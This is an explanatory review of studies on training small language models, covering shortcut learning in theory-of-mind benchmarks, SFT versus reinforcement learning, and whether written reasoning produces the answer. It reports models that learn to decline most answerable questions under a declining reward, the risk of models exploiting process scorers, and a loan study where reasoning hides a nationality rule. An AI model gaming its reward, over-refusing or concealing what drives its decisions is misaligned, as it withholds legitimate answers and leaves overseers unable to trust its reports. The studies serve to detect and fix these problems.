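| Model | Correctly declined | Correct answers when the documents sufficed | Wrongly declined when the documents sufficed |
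|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 62.7% | 43.1% | 9.9% |
| Correctness reward | 94.6% | 48.5% | 35.9% |
| With relevance reward | 90.3% | 54.4% | 28.2% |

The reward for declining also created a shortcut. When Rajapakse and de Rijke mixed irrelevant documents with the useful ones, the model trained without the relevance reward declined to answer 92% of the answerable questions in one dataset.

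The reward makes this sensible for a weak model. Let q be the chance that the documents lack the answer, and p the model's chance of answering correctly if they contain it. Declining is right with probability q, and answering is right with probability p(1 − q), so declining has the higher expected reward whenever

q > p / (1 + p)

With p = 0.5, the model should decline as soon as q exceeds one third, even though the documents probably contain the answer. This threshold is lower for less able models. Developers could reduce the penalty for a wrong answer or the bonus for declining, but the model would then give more unsupported answers.

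### The cost of checking steps, and how models can game the checks

A program can check a final answer with almost no computation, but rewards that rely on other models need more. Mang and colleagues needed one Gemini call per problem for the rubric. They also needed a trained scorer to read every solution during training, at least 100,000 in total. They estimate that having Gemini score the steps directly would have taken about 200 calls per problem. HIPPO needs extra hinted solutions for every correct attempt. Its judge compares each pair in both orders to cancel any preference for the first, so four hinted solutions require eight judgements. To train their 3-billion-parameter model, Rajapakse and de Rijke ran a 7-billion-parameter ranking model and an 8-billion-parameter model that scored general quality.

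A process reward also replaces a simple check with a judgement that can be wrong. Of the solutions that Mang and colleagues' scorer gave full marks, 17.6% were unsound. If a model finds an unsound style of solution that gets full marks, training will make that style more common. The scorer stays fixed while the model changes. Mang and colleagues list this as a limitation, though their concern is that the scorer may undervalue new and valid solutions.

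Mang and colleagues consider one form of gaming, in which a model earns marks by writing more. Solutions did become longer under the rubric reward, but the team rejects this explanation because longer solutions were less likely to be sound (a correlation of −0.24). That correlation doesn't rule out gaming, because the scorer could still have given longer solutions higher marks even though they were less often sound. Testing for this requires the correlation between length and marks.

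The relevance reward has a similar weakness, because a model might score well by restating the question at length. None of these experiments directly tested whether a small model learns to exploit a process reward, so the risk is inferred from the scorers' errors. Developers can watch for it by regularly having a person or a different model check a sample of the solutions that received full marks. If the share of unsound solutions rises while the average mark also rises, the model is learning to exploit the scorer.

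## Whether the data or the training method decides

Most comparisons of SFT and reinforcement learning use a single dataset, so they can't show whether other data would have changed the result. For example, Chu and colleagues found that models trained with reinforcement learning did better when the rules changed, but more varied prompts later gave SFT much of the same benefit. To separate the two influences, Zhong, Lai and colleagues (2026) varied both the data and the method in *From Shortcuts to Reasoning*, using Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters. Their task was theory of mind, which means working out what the characters in a story believe, want or intend.

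### A rule that solves 99% of the hardest questions

Suppose Anna, Ben and Carl see an apple in a box. Anna leaves. Ben moves the apple to a drawer and leaves, and then Carl moves it to a basket. "Where does Anna think the apple is?" is a first-order question. "Where does Anna think Ben thinks Carl thinks the apple is?" is a third-order question, because it nests three beliefs. The answer to both is the box, where Anna last saw the apple.

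Zhong and colleagues first trained a model on Hi-ToM, a collection of computer-generated stories of this kind. The model scored above 95% on third- and fourth-order questions but only 89.5% on the easier ones, and its written reasoning was incoherent. A manual check found that most questions can be answered by naming the place where the object was when the first character in the question left. This rule works for both questions about Anna. It fails for "Where does Carl think Ben thinks the apple is?", because it gives the basket, where the apple is when Carl leaves, but Carl saw Ben put it in the drawer. The rule solves 95% of all Hi-ToM questions and 99% of the third- and fourth-order ones, so questions on which it fails must be rare.

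This led Zhong and colleagues to audit eight theory-of-mind datasets for shortcuts:

1. They showed a language model a sample of questions, balanced by type, order and answer, and asked it to propose shortcut rules.
2. They wrote each rule as a small program and ran it on other questions from the same dataset.
3. They counted a rule as a shortcut if it beat both random guessing and always giving the most common answer by at least 20 points, and if chance was an unlikely explanation (p < 0.05).
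4. They separately measured how well surface features, such as the length of an answer option, predicted which option was correct.

Hi-ToM, ExploreToM, FANToM and ToMi all failed. In ExploreToM, 58% of the questions ask about a room, and naming the only or most prominent room in the story is right 98% of the time. For the other 42%, naming the last container mentioned is right 72% of the time. Together the two rules solve 87% of the dataset, and a third rule raises this to 91%. In some FANToM questions, one of the two options is that the text "does not provide" the information, and the other option is always correct.

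A dataset can pass the audit and still contain weak shortcuts, such as a rule that answers 69% of balanced yes/no questions correctly. A model that relies on such a rule has a loss of at least 0.62 nats, close to the 0.69 of a coin toss, so learning the intended procedure would still lower its loss a lot. The bigger risk is a strong rule that the language model didn't propose, and Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that they may have missed some shortcuts.

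### Training on data with shortcuts

Zhong and colleagues trained both models on ExploreToM in three ways. SFT used the answers alone. Reinforcement learning (RL) rewarded correct answers, either after written reasoning or with the model answering at once. They then tested the models on ExploreToM and on Hi-ToM, which was new to them:

| Training | 3B: ExploreToM | 3B: Hi-ToM | 7B: ExploreToM | 7B: Hi-ToM |
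|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.5% | 38.5% | 62.0% | 43.6% |
| SFT, answers only | 96.4% | 32.5% | 95.8% | 34.2% |
| RL, answers only | 95.8% | 32.0% | 96.1% | 34.0% |
| RL with reasoning | 93.2% | 31.3% | 94.3% | 35.3% |

Every method brought the model to 93 to 96% on the familiar dataset but made it worse on the other one. Having the model write out its reasoning didn't prevent this. On a scale of 0 to 10, judge models rated the logical consistency of the reasoning at 4.5 before RL and 1.0 after it. The reward didn't favour sound reasoning, because the model could earn it on about nine questions in ten by following a few simple rules.

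Hi-ToM failed the same audit, though, so a model could score well on it with a different shortcut. The low scores show that what the models learned from ExploreToM did not carry over to Hi-ToM, but they are a poor measure of how much reasoning ability the models lost.

An earlier study, *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind* (Sarangi and Salam, 2025), avoids this problem. It trained Qwen2.5-7B with rewards on each of the seven possible combinations of Hi-ToM, FANToM and ExploreToM, then tested it on OpenToM, which later passed the audit. The untrained model scored 59.2% when told to reason step by step. The seven trained models scored between 56.9% and 61.8%, although they had also written out their reasoning during training.

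Within a dataset, the gains were also limited to some types of question. Training on FANToM raised accuracy on its two-way questions about false beliefs from 27.0% to 91.5%. On questions about the same conversations that required listing the characters who knew something, the trained model scored 40.9%, compared with 43.0% for the untrained one.

Sarangi and Salam found the same reversal of difficulty on Hi-ToM. Before training, the model solved 65.8% of first-order questions and 34.2% of fourth-order questions. After training on only the first three orders, it solved 73.3% and 94.2%. They suspected a pattern in the story templates that becomes more reliable at higher orders. The rule about the first character's exit fits this description.

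Sarangi and Salam conclude that small models do not learn a general theory of mind from rewards. But all three of their training sets failed the later audit, so the cause may be the data rather than the rewards or model size.

Data with shortcuts can also make SFT look like the better method. Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Theory of Mind Benchmarks Need Explicit Human-like Reasoning in Language Models?*, trained Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on 3,200 questions from ExploreToM and new Hi-ToM-style stories. On unseen fourth-order questions, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 94.0% after SFT on answers alone and 82.8% after RL with reasoning. During RL, the 1.5-billion-parameter model's responses became 88% shorter while its accuracy on Hi-ToM rose from 40.7% to 79.2%. A simple rule that gives the answer would explain this, because writing out each character's beliefs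 would then add nothing to the reward.

The training method still mattered for other abilities. SFT on these answers cut accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, to almost zero, while RL left it roughly unchanged. Lu, Zhang and colleagues conclude that the benchmarks may be solvable without explicit reasoning about beliefs, and the audit supports this.

### Training on audited data

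On datasets that passed the audit, the methods came apart. OpenToM consists of written stories, and ToMATO of conversations. The table gives averages over three runs:

| Training | OpenToM, 3B | OpenToM, 7B | ToMATO, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.6% | 46.4% | 67.5% |
| SFT, answers only | 77.4% | 83.1% | 87.9% |
| RL, answers only | 60.1% | 78.7% | 87.1% |
| RL with reasoning | 83.0% | 89.1% | 90.0% |

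RL with reasoning was the best method in all three columns. On OpenToM, its advantage over SFT for the 7-billion-parameter model came from second-order questions (87.7% against 77.3%) and questions about a character's attitude (76% against 65%). Both methods averaged 95.0% on first-order questions.

RL without written reasoning did worse than SFT, but the gap varied widely. On ToMATO, it was only 0.8 points. For the 7-billion-parameter model on OpenToM, nearly all of the gap came from the attitude questions, where accuracy stayed at 36%, the same as before training. On the other six question types, the model averaged 85.8% with RL and 86.2% with SFT. The 3-billion-parameter model struggled with more question types. On yes/no questions about whether one character thinks that another believes an object is still in its original place, it scored 50% both before and after training.

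Zhong and colleagues suggest that the steps are too hard for a model to carry out without writing them down. Another possible reason is that GRPO, their training algorithm, doesn't change the weights when every attempt in a group gets the same reward. A model that answers at once may give the same answer in all eight attempts. Written reasoning makes the attempts differ, so more groups contain both successes and failures. Zhong and colleagues don't report how many groups had equal rewards, which would test this explanation.

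### Edited stories

High accuracy on audited data could still come from an undiscovered shortcut. To check, Zhong and colleagues had GPT-5 make small edits that reversed the right answer, such as changing "like" to "dislike". A model that ignores the edited word will give its old answer and be wrong:

| Training (7B) | OpenToM: original | OpenToM: edited | ToMATO: original | ToMATO: edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
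| SFT, answers only | 83.1% | 66.0% | 87.9% | 73.8% |
| RL with reasoning | 89.1% | 81.2% | 90.0% | 85.3% |

These averages also limit how often a model can have solved both versions of a story. If a is its accuracy on the originals and b its accuracy on the edited versions, then the share of its correct originals that it also solved after the edit lies between

(a + b − 1) / a and b / a

On OpenToM, this gives 59 to 79% for SFT and 79 to 91% for RL with reasoning. A manual check found that some of the remaining errors came from edits that had left the right answer ambiguous.

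SFT's large drop also suggests that OpenToM contains patterns the audit missed, and that models relied on them more after SFT than after RL. This is the study's best evidence that the training method can affect reliance on shortcuts when the data stay the same.

Changing the setting gave a similar result. When GPT-5 rewrote the household stories to take place in hospitals, museums and airports without changing their logic, accuracy fell from 83.1% to 76.0% for SFT, but only from 89.1% to 88.2% for RL with reasoning.

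Transfer to other datasets was weaker. After training on OpenToM, the RL model scored 70.4% on ToMATO, 2.9 points above the untrained model's 67.5%. The SFT model scored 56.8%, a loss of 10.7 points that is more striking than RL's gain. The RL model also rose from 62.0% to 71.0% on ExploreToM, but some of that gain could come from shortcuts, because ExploreToM failed the audit. The clean evidence that RL taught a transferable skill is therefore the 2.9-point gain on ToMATO.

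### SFT never got to reason

RL with reasoning differs from the SFT baseline in two ways, since it uses a reward and it has the model write out its reasoning. Four combinations are possible, and Zhong and colleagues tested three of them. For the 3-billion-parameter model on OpenToM, the results were:

| | Answers only | With written reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 77.4% | Not tested |
| RL | 60.1% | 83.0% |

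Under reward training, adding written reasoning raised accuracy by 22.9 points. When training used answers alone, switching from SFT to a reward lowered accuracy by 17.3 points. Testing whether the reward is necessary would require comparing the two methods with written reasoning in both, and Zhong and colleagues confirm in the appendix that they did not do this. They say they wanted both methods to learn from final answers only, because written solutions require human annotators or a stronger model.

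But SFT doesn't need either of these, because it can use the model's own correct solutions, as in Setlur and colleagues' experiments. Selecting these solutions requires the same answer checks as the reward. Training on them would also let the SFT model reason before each test answer, giving it the extra computation that the RL model had.

Earlier results don't establish how well such a baseline would do. Worked solutions helped models trained with SFT solve harder puzzles in Lin, Sang and colleagues' experiments, but training on them generalised less well than training with rewards in those of Vashishtha and colleagues.

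Zhong and colleagues also used different learning rates, 2 × 10⁻⁵ for RL and 10⁻⁶ for SFT, and don't report tuning either one. It is therefore unknown how much of the 6-point advantage on OpenToM comes from the reward rather than the rest of the training recipe.

### Does reinforcement learning just choose better examples?

Another explanation for RL's advantage is that it learns from a different part of the dataset. GRPO updates the model only on questions it answers correctly in some attempts and incorrectly in others, while SFT trains on every question. In *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?*, Lu, Feng and colleagues (2026) propose that this filtering explains RL's advantage. If so, SFT on the same questions should do as well as RL.

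They tested this on vision-language models, which take images as well as text, with 3 and 7 billion parameters. The tasks were naming the object in a picture and locating an object from a description. The model attempted each training example eight times. An example counted as easy if all eight attempts were right, hard if all were wrong, and medium otherwise.

Lu, Feng and colleagues first ran SFT separately on equal numbers of easy, medium and hard pictures. For the 7-billion-parameter model, training on either medium or hard examples raised accuracy on ordinary photographs by about 7 points. On paintings, cartoons and other artistic versions of the objects, medium examples raised accuracy by 1.4 points, while hard examples lowered it by 14.1.

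They then compared full SFT and GRPO with SFT on filtered data. The table shows average accuracy on four out-of-distribution tests, two for each task:

| Training | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on all examples | 56.5% | 57.6% |
| GRPO on all examples | 58.3% | 59.5% |
| SFT on medium examples | 59.0% | 60.4% |
| SFT on easy and medium examples | 59.4% | 61.1% |

The last figure is the average of the four published scores. Lu, Feng and colleagues report it as 62.1%, apparently because of an arithmetic error, but the ranking is the same with either figure. Filtered SFT also took only a fifth to a third as long as GRPO, including sorting the examples.

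Including just 5% hard examples in the data lowered the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on artistic pictures by 3.7 points compared with including none. Hard examples produced larger gradients throughout training, so each had more influence on the weights. Some may also have been ambiguous or mislabelled, in which case removing them would help for reasons unrelated to RL.

The filtering explanation is convincing for these tasks, though most of the gain from filtering came from naming objects. On locating objects, GRPO was still the best method for the 3-billion-parameter model. The experiments also did not test reliance on a known shortcut, and for that purpose filtering can backfire. In the toy task about a + b, with 950 training questions that fit the shortcut and 50 that don't, there are two cases:

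- If the model always uses the shortcut, it fails all eight attempts at each of the 50 exceptions. Filtering discards them as hard and leaves only questions on which the shortcut works.
- If the model adds the numbers in a quarter of its attempts, it fails all eight attempts at an exception only 10% of the time (0.75⁸). About 45 exceptions then count as medium. The other 950 questions count as easy, so training on medium examples alone would concentrate on the cases where the shortcut fails.

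Developers who filter this way should therefore read a sample of the hard examples before discarding them. If the labels are correct and the same wrong rule explains the failures, those examples are the most useful ones to train on, perhaps with worked solutions added.

Filtering also cannot explain all of the theory-of-mind results. RL on answers alone filters its questions in the same way, yet it did worse than SFT on OpenToM. It may have filtered out too many questions, if immediate answers varied too little between attempts. Zhong and colleagues did not try SFT on filtered data, so some of the advantage of RL with reasoning may still have come from filtering.

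A last experiment by Lu, Feng and colleagues gives a hint about the missing SFT baseline. They trained the vision-language models on school-level maths and science problems and had the models write out their reasoning under every method. SFT on the model's own correct solutions scored within about half a point of GRPO at both model sizes. SFT on a large teacher's solutions did slightly better than GRPO, and filtering out the easy and hard problems added about 1.5 points. When models trained with either method could write out their reasoning, reward training had no clear advantage over SFT, at least on these benchmarks.

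### One dataset, six objectives

The opposite approach is to keep the data the same and change only the loss. Vennemeyer, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Objective Matters*, compared six objectives on models of 2 to 9 billion parameters, with the same LoRA settings throughout:

- SFT.
- DPO.
- ORPO, which adds a preference term to the SFT loss.
- KL-regularised fine-tuning, which penalises the model for moving away from its original behaviour.
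- Conditional fine-tuning, which puts a marker such as "safe" or "unsafe" before each example.
- Inoculation prompting, which adds an explicit request for bad behaviour to half of the training prompts, so that the model associates such behaviour with being asked for it.

They measured task accuracy, how often jailbreak prompts got the model to comply with harmful requests, and how far its answers to personality questions shifted towards traits such as narcissism. None of these measures shows whether a model relies on a shortcut.

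The training objectives left models about equally vulnerable to jailbreaks after 25,000 to 50,000 tokens, and differences appeared only at 200,000 tokens and above. After 800,000 tokens of grade-school maths, Llama 3.1 8B trained with inoculation prompting solved 73.5% of the test problems, and jailbreaks succeeded 9.3% of the time. With ORPO, it solved 60.0%, and jailbreaks succeeded 8.7% of the time. SFT and DPO made the model more vulnerable as training went on. At the largest token counts, SFT also produced the clearest personality drift, while ORPO and KL regularisation produced almost none.

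The evidence on jailbreaks is less consistent than this summary suggests. On the maths data, the average jailbreak success rate across all attacks and amounts of training was 8.5% after SFT, the second-lowest of the six methods, and 11.5% after KL regularisation, the highest. On the other three datasets, all the averages were between 10.8% and 12.4%, with overlapping margins of error. The methods did not use quite the same data either, because DPO and ORPO also trained on unsafe answers marked as worse.

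The result about timing is the most useful one for shortcuts, since a comparison of objectives after a short run may find no difference simply because the models have changed too little. Vennemeyer and colleagues did not include reinforcement learning on the model's own attempts, so their study does not show whether rewards do better than SFT on the same data. A direct test would plant a cue in one dataset, train with each objective at several budgets, and measure accuracy where the cue points to the wrong answer. Shuieh and colleagues came close to this test with SFT, DPO and KTO, but their training settings differed too much between methods.

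## Whether the written reasoning produces the answer

Behavioural tests can show that a reasoning model answers correctly where shortcuts fail. This finding is easy to confuse with the claim that the steps the model writes lead it to the answer, but either can be true without the other.

Lin, Xie and colleagues trained a GPT-2 model on equations arranged in the order of calculation. It got the right answers without writing any steps, even where the shortcut fails, so it did the whole calculation internally. If it had also been trained to write an explanation, its answers might not have depended on what it wrote.

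Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, provide the opposite case. They trained Gemma 3 1B with outcome rewards on arithmetic questions that came with a professor's guess, which was right 75% of the time. The model learned to follow the guess and seldom mentioned it. They then tried several changes to the weight updates to weaken the direct route from question to answer, such as stopping the answer's tokens from attending to the question. With these changes, the model usually wrote the guess into its reasoning. Under most of the methods, altering the guess in the reasoning affected the answer about as much as altering it in the question, or more. The written reasoning therefore helped to produce the answer, but accuracy mostly still levelled off near 75% because the model kept following the guess.

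### Causal importance and sufficiency

Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, introduced two measures of written reasoning. For causal importance (CIR), they cut the reasoning short and make the model answer at once. Let pₖ be the probability of the model's original answer after the first k of T tokens, and p_T the probability after all of them. Then

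CIR = (1/T) · Σₖ JS(pₖ, p_T)

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far apart two probabilities are:

JS(p, q) = H((p + q)/2) − ½H(p) − ½H(q), with H(p) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

It is 0 when the probabilities are equal and at most ln 2, about 0.693.

Suppose two models both answer the question "What is 17 × 24?" by writing "17 × 20 = 340. 17 × 4 = 68. 340 + 68 = 408." One needs these steps and the other already knows the answer. With invented probabilities, and each sentence treated as a single token, their scores are:

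| Reasoning kept | Needs the steps: chance of 408 | JS | Knows the answer: chance of 408 | JS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First sentence | 5% | 0.565 | 97% | 0.003 |
| First two | 40% | 0.251 | 98% | 0.001 |
| All three | 99% | 0 | 99% | 0 |
| Average (CIR) | | 0.272 | | 0.001 |

To measure sufficiency (SR), the researchers delete the answer from the reasoning and give the rest to a checker, GPT-4o-mini, once with the question and once without. SR is 1 if the checker gives the same answer both times and 0 otherwise. Here the checker can add 340 and 68 without seeing the question, so SR is 1 for both models, although only one of them needed the steps. If the reasoning had been "Multiply the two numbers carefully", the checker would have needed the question, and SR would have been 0. A low score is good evidence that the reasoning is vague, though a high score doesn't guarantee that every step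 is there.

### Forty tasks for a 3-billion-parameter model

Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B with GRPO on 40 tasks from Reasoning Gym, a collection of program-generated puzzles such as rotating a matrix or counting the ones in a binary number. Each task had 20,000 training questions. During training, causal importance fell on 19 tasks and sufficiency fell on 17. Causal importance ended below 0.1 on 18 of the 40 tasks. In some matrix puzzles, the reasoning shrank to a general plan with no intermediate results. Llama 3.2 3B, trained on the same tasks, ended up writing only "reasoning process here", the placeholder from its instructions, on a number puzzle called futoshiki.

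To test whether the models needed to write out their reasoning, the researchers repeated the training with a prompt that made the model answer immediately. On tasks where both measures had ended below 0.15, the models trained without reasoning were on average 5.3 points more accurate than those trained with it. On tasks where at least one measure had ended high, the models trained with reasoning were 18 points more accurate.

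Outcome rewards sometimes improve the reasoning too. On the hardest problems in the MATH dataset, the same kind of training raised accuracy from 11% to 56%, causal importance from 0.23 to 0.51 and sufficiency from 0.23 to 0.42. A small model probably cannot solve many of these problems without writing anything down, so attempts with useful steps earn more reward. On Reasoning Gym, causal importance and sufficiency rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy rose by more than 50 points. Both rose on MATH with a 45-point gain, which suggests that 50 points is not a sharp threshold.

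Model size also matters. The 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model ended with low scores on most tasks, while the 7-billion-parameter one more often ended with high sufficiency, although causal importance stayed near zero on some tasks. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) reports a similar result on another benchmark, RFEval, where reinforcement learning lowered faithfulness by 10 to 14 points while accuracy held steady.

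### Expert solutions and added rewards

The first repair that Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues tried was a little SFT before reinforcement learning. They chose eight tasks on which both measures had ended near zero and had o3-mini, a stronger model, write step-by-step solutions. They trained Qwen only on the steps and left out the final answers. The approximate scores after reinforcement learning were:

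| Expert solutions | Causal importance | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | below 0.1 |
| 2 to 8 | 0.18–0.28 | 0.45–0.5 |
| 64 | 0.4 | 0.65 |
| 512 | 0.4 | 0.75 |

Accuracy levelled off at about 30% without expert solutions and reached roughly 50 to 63% with the larger sets of solutions. The model evidently had room to improve on these tasks, and worked steps helped.

The second repair needs no expert solutions. It adds one of the two measures to the outcome reward:

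reward = outcome + α · SR, or reward = outcome + β · CIR

A weight of 1.0 worked best for both. Rewarding one measure generally raised the other as well, and final accuracy stayed close to that of the outcome reward alone. A model could inflate its sufficiency score by repeating the question in its reasoning, so the researchers also used a stricter version that deletes paraphrases of the question. Scores on this version rose too. But where the original model almost never succeeded, the added rewards did not reliably raise accuracy. They also don't check whether the steps are correct, as a process reward does.

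*CRoS* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a more serious problem with rewarding causal importance. After training on two Reasoning Gym puzzles with the CIR reward, Gemma 3 4B was less accurate on five other puzzles than the untrained model. Its reasoning averaged 316 tokens, compared with 1,890 under the plain outcome reward, and only 30% of its texts explicitly derived the answer. The CIR reward encourages this because a model can score well by writing little that points to the answer before the end.

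CRoS, their alternative, keeps every line of the reasoning and shuffles the order. If ℓ is the average log probability per token of the model's answer, the score is

F = ℓ(original order) − average of ℓ(shuffled orders)

Among correct attempts at the same question, those with a higher F earn more. The table also shows how often the reasoning acknowledged a hint, such as a professor's suggested answer, that had changed the model's answer:

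| Training | Accuracy on new puzzles | Hints acknowledged |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37.0% | 20.2% |
| Outcome reward | 41.8% | 18.8% |
| Outcome and CIR | 34.2% | 10.7% |
| Outcome and SR | 43.8% | 13.3% |
| Outcome and CRoS | 46.8% | 34.0% |

The evidence against the CIR reward is stronger than the evidence that CRoS improves accuracy. On 500 problems, with many attempts sampled for each, the average success rate per attempt was 45.8% with CRoS, 44.2% with the outcome reward and 34.0% with CIR. CRoS therefore beat the outcome reward by only 1.6 points, while CIR trailed it by about 10.

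CRoS also calculates F with a frozen copy of the original model, so a high score shows that the order of the steps affects that copy, but the trained model may use its reasoning differently. After CRoS training, the model followed hints more often than after ordinary outcome training (21.8% against 13.9%), and on one test it declined only 4.0% of unanswerable questions, compared with 7.6% after ordinary training. Yu, Chen and colleagues suggest that a model that relies more on its reasoning is also more easily influenced by whatever it writes there.

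### Loan decisions by nationality

Reasoning can also produce an answer without revealing what determined it. In *Do models say what they learn?* (Arditi and colleagues, 2025), a preliminary study, Qwen2.5-7B acted as a loan officer and had to write an analysis before approving or rejecting each applicant. The outcome reward followed a hidden rule to approve every Canadian and reject every American. After training, 99.5% of the model's decisions on 2,000 new applications followed the rule.

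Its analyses mentioned nationality about as often after training (43.9% of cases) as before (42.8%), mostly when summarising the application and never as a reason. For two applicants who differed only in nationality, the model called the same $1,090 gap between income and expenses a minor concern for the Canadian and a sign of high risk for the American.

Arditi and colleagues then took 1,200 responses that did not mention nationality, swapped the nationality in the application, kept the old analysis, and had the model decide again. About 85% of the decisions stayed the same, so the analysis largely determined the decision, even though a reader could not learn the rule from it. In a follow-up, they kept only the first half of each analysis and let the model write the rest. Only 37% of the decisions stayed the same, so the decisions depended heavily on the second half.

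In the online discussion, one critic objected that the model may decide before it writes, and then use the analysis to record its decision. *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models* (2026) uses the term "post-hoc rationalisation" for reasoning that works backwards from a fixed answer. It attributes the problem to training that rewards right answers whether or not they depend on the reasoning. The critic also predicted that with longer or more varied training, the model would start to ignore its analysis and look only at the nationality.

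The loan study is limited because it used only one model, whose earlier training may have discouraged it from citing nationality, and a rule so simple that applying it takes no reasoning.

### Vestigial reasoning

A model may keep writing an analysis it does not need. *Vestigial reasoning in RL* (2025), an online essay, compares such text to a vestigial organ. Reinforcement learning makes everything in a successful attempt more likely, including sentences that contributed nothing to the answer. Early in training, useful written steps may also earn more reward. If the model then learns to find the answer internally just as reliably, the steps no longer bring extra reward, but nothing removes them unless the training penalises length.

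The loan study offers some support for this account. Arditi and colleagues also tried other rules, based on attributes such as age, education and income. After training, the model tended to cite an attribute more often if citing it had correlated with right answers before training, and less often if it had correlated with wrong ones. For example, suppose the rule is to approve only applicants who spend more than they earn. An untrained model that gives weight to income will usually choose wrongly, so the reward favours analyses that downplay income.

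For the essay, Arditi also made the trained loan model decide without writing an analysis. Its decisions followed the nationality rule in 73.6% of cases with the original prompt and 81.3% with a prompt that asked only for a decision. Guessing would give 50%, so the model could often apply the rule directly. The essay attributes the remaining gap to the unfamiliar format, but the model may also have relied on its analysis. In the experiment with swapped nationalities, it usually followed the analysis when the application and the analysis pointed to different decisions. It seems to have learned both to apply the rule directly and to follow the analysis, so "vestigial" describes only part of what the analysis did.

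A length penalty would probably remove text that serves no purpose. The essay advises against one, because it could also teach the model to hide information in fewer words.

### Does low causal importance prove a shortcut?

A model can reason internally and write little or nothing that affects its answer, so finding that the written steps have little effect does not prove that the model took a shortcut. For puzzles such as counting bits, it may learn a sound procedure that fits into a single pass through its layers. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues attribute some of the gains on matrix puzzles to shortcuts, but they do not report testing the models on questions where a particular shortcut would fail. Training without reasoning did about as well on many of these tasks, so the written steps were unnecessary for them, whether the model used a shortcut or a sound procedure.

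Causal importance can be low even when the answer depends on what the model wrote. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, found that reasoning models often settle on an answer in a single step, well before they stop writing. If the first tenth of a text completely determines the answer, CIR can be at most about 0.1 × 0.693 = 0.07, because it averages over the whole text.

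High scores can also mislead, because some of the change in a model's answers after its reasoning is cut short may come from the interruption rather than the missing steps. *The Detection-Extraction Gap* (2026) reports that forcing a model to answer early failed on nearly half of the problems whose answer was already recoverable from the unfinished reasoning.

Tests that remove the reasoning altogether can also rank models wrongly. Jia and colleagues compared two models on questions where a hint had changed the answer. Qwen3-8B acknowledged the hint in 89.4% of cases and a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model in 54.3%, but removing the reasoning affected Qwen's answers less.

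The eight tasks with expert solutions provide better evidence that the model lacked a reliable internal procedure, because worked steps raised its accuracy from about 30% to as much as 63%. This still doesn't show that it had been using a shortcut, since it may have had a sound procedure that often failed.

If the written reasoning has little causal effect on the answer, a developer can train a second copy of the model to answer immediately, then test both copies on questions where the suspected shortcut gives the wrong answer. If both do well, the model probably has a sound internal procedure, and the task doesn't require the written steps. If both give the answers the shortcut predicts, the shortcut is the likely cause, even if the written reasoning looks convincing.
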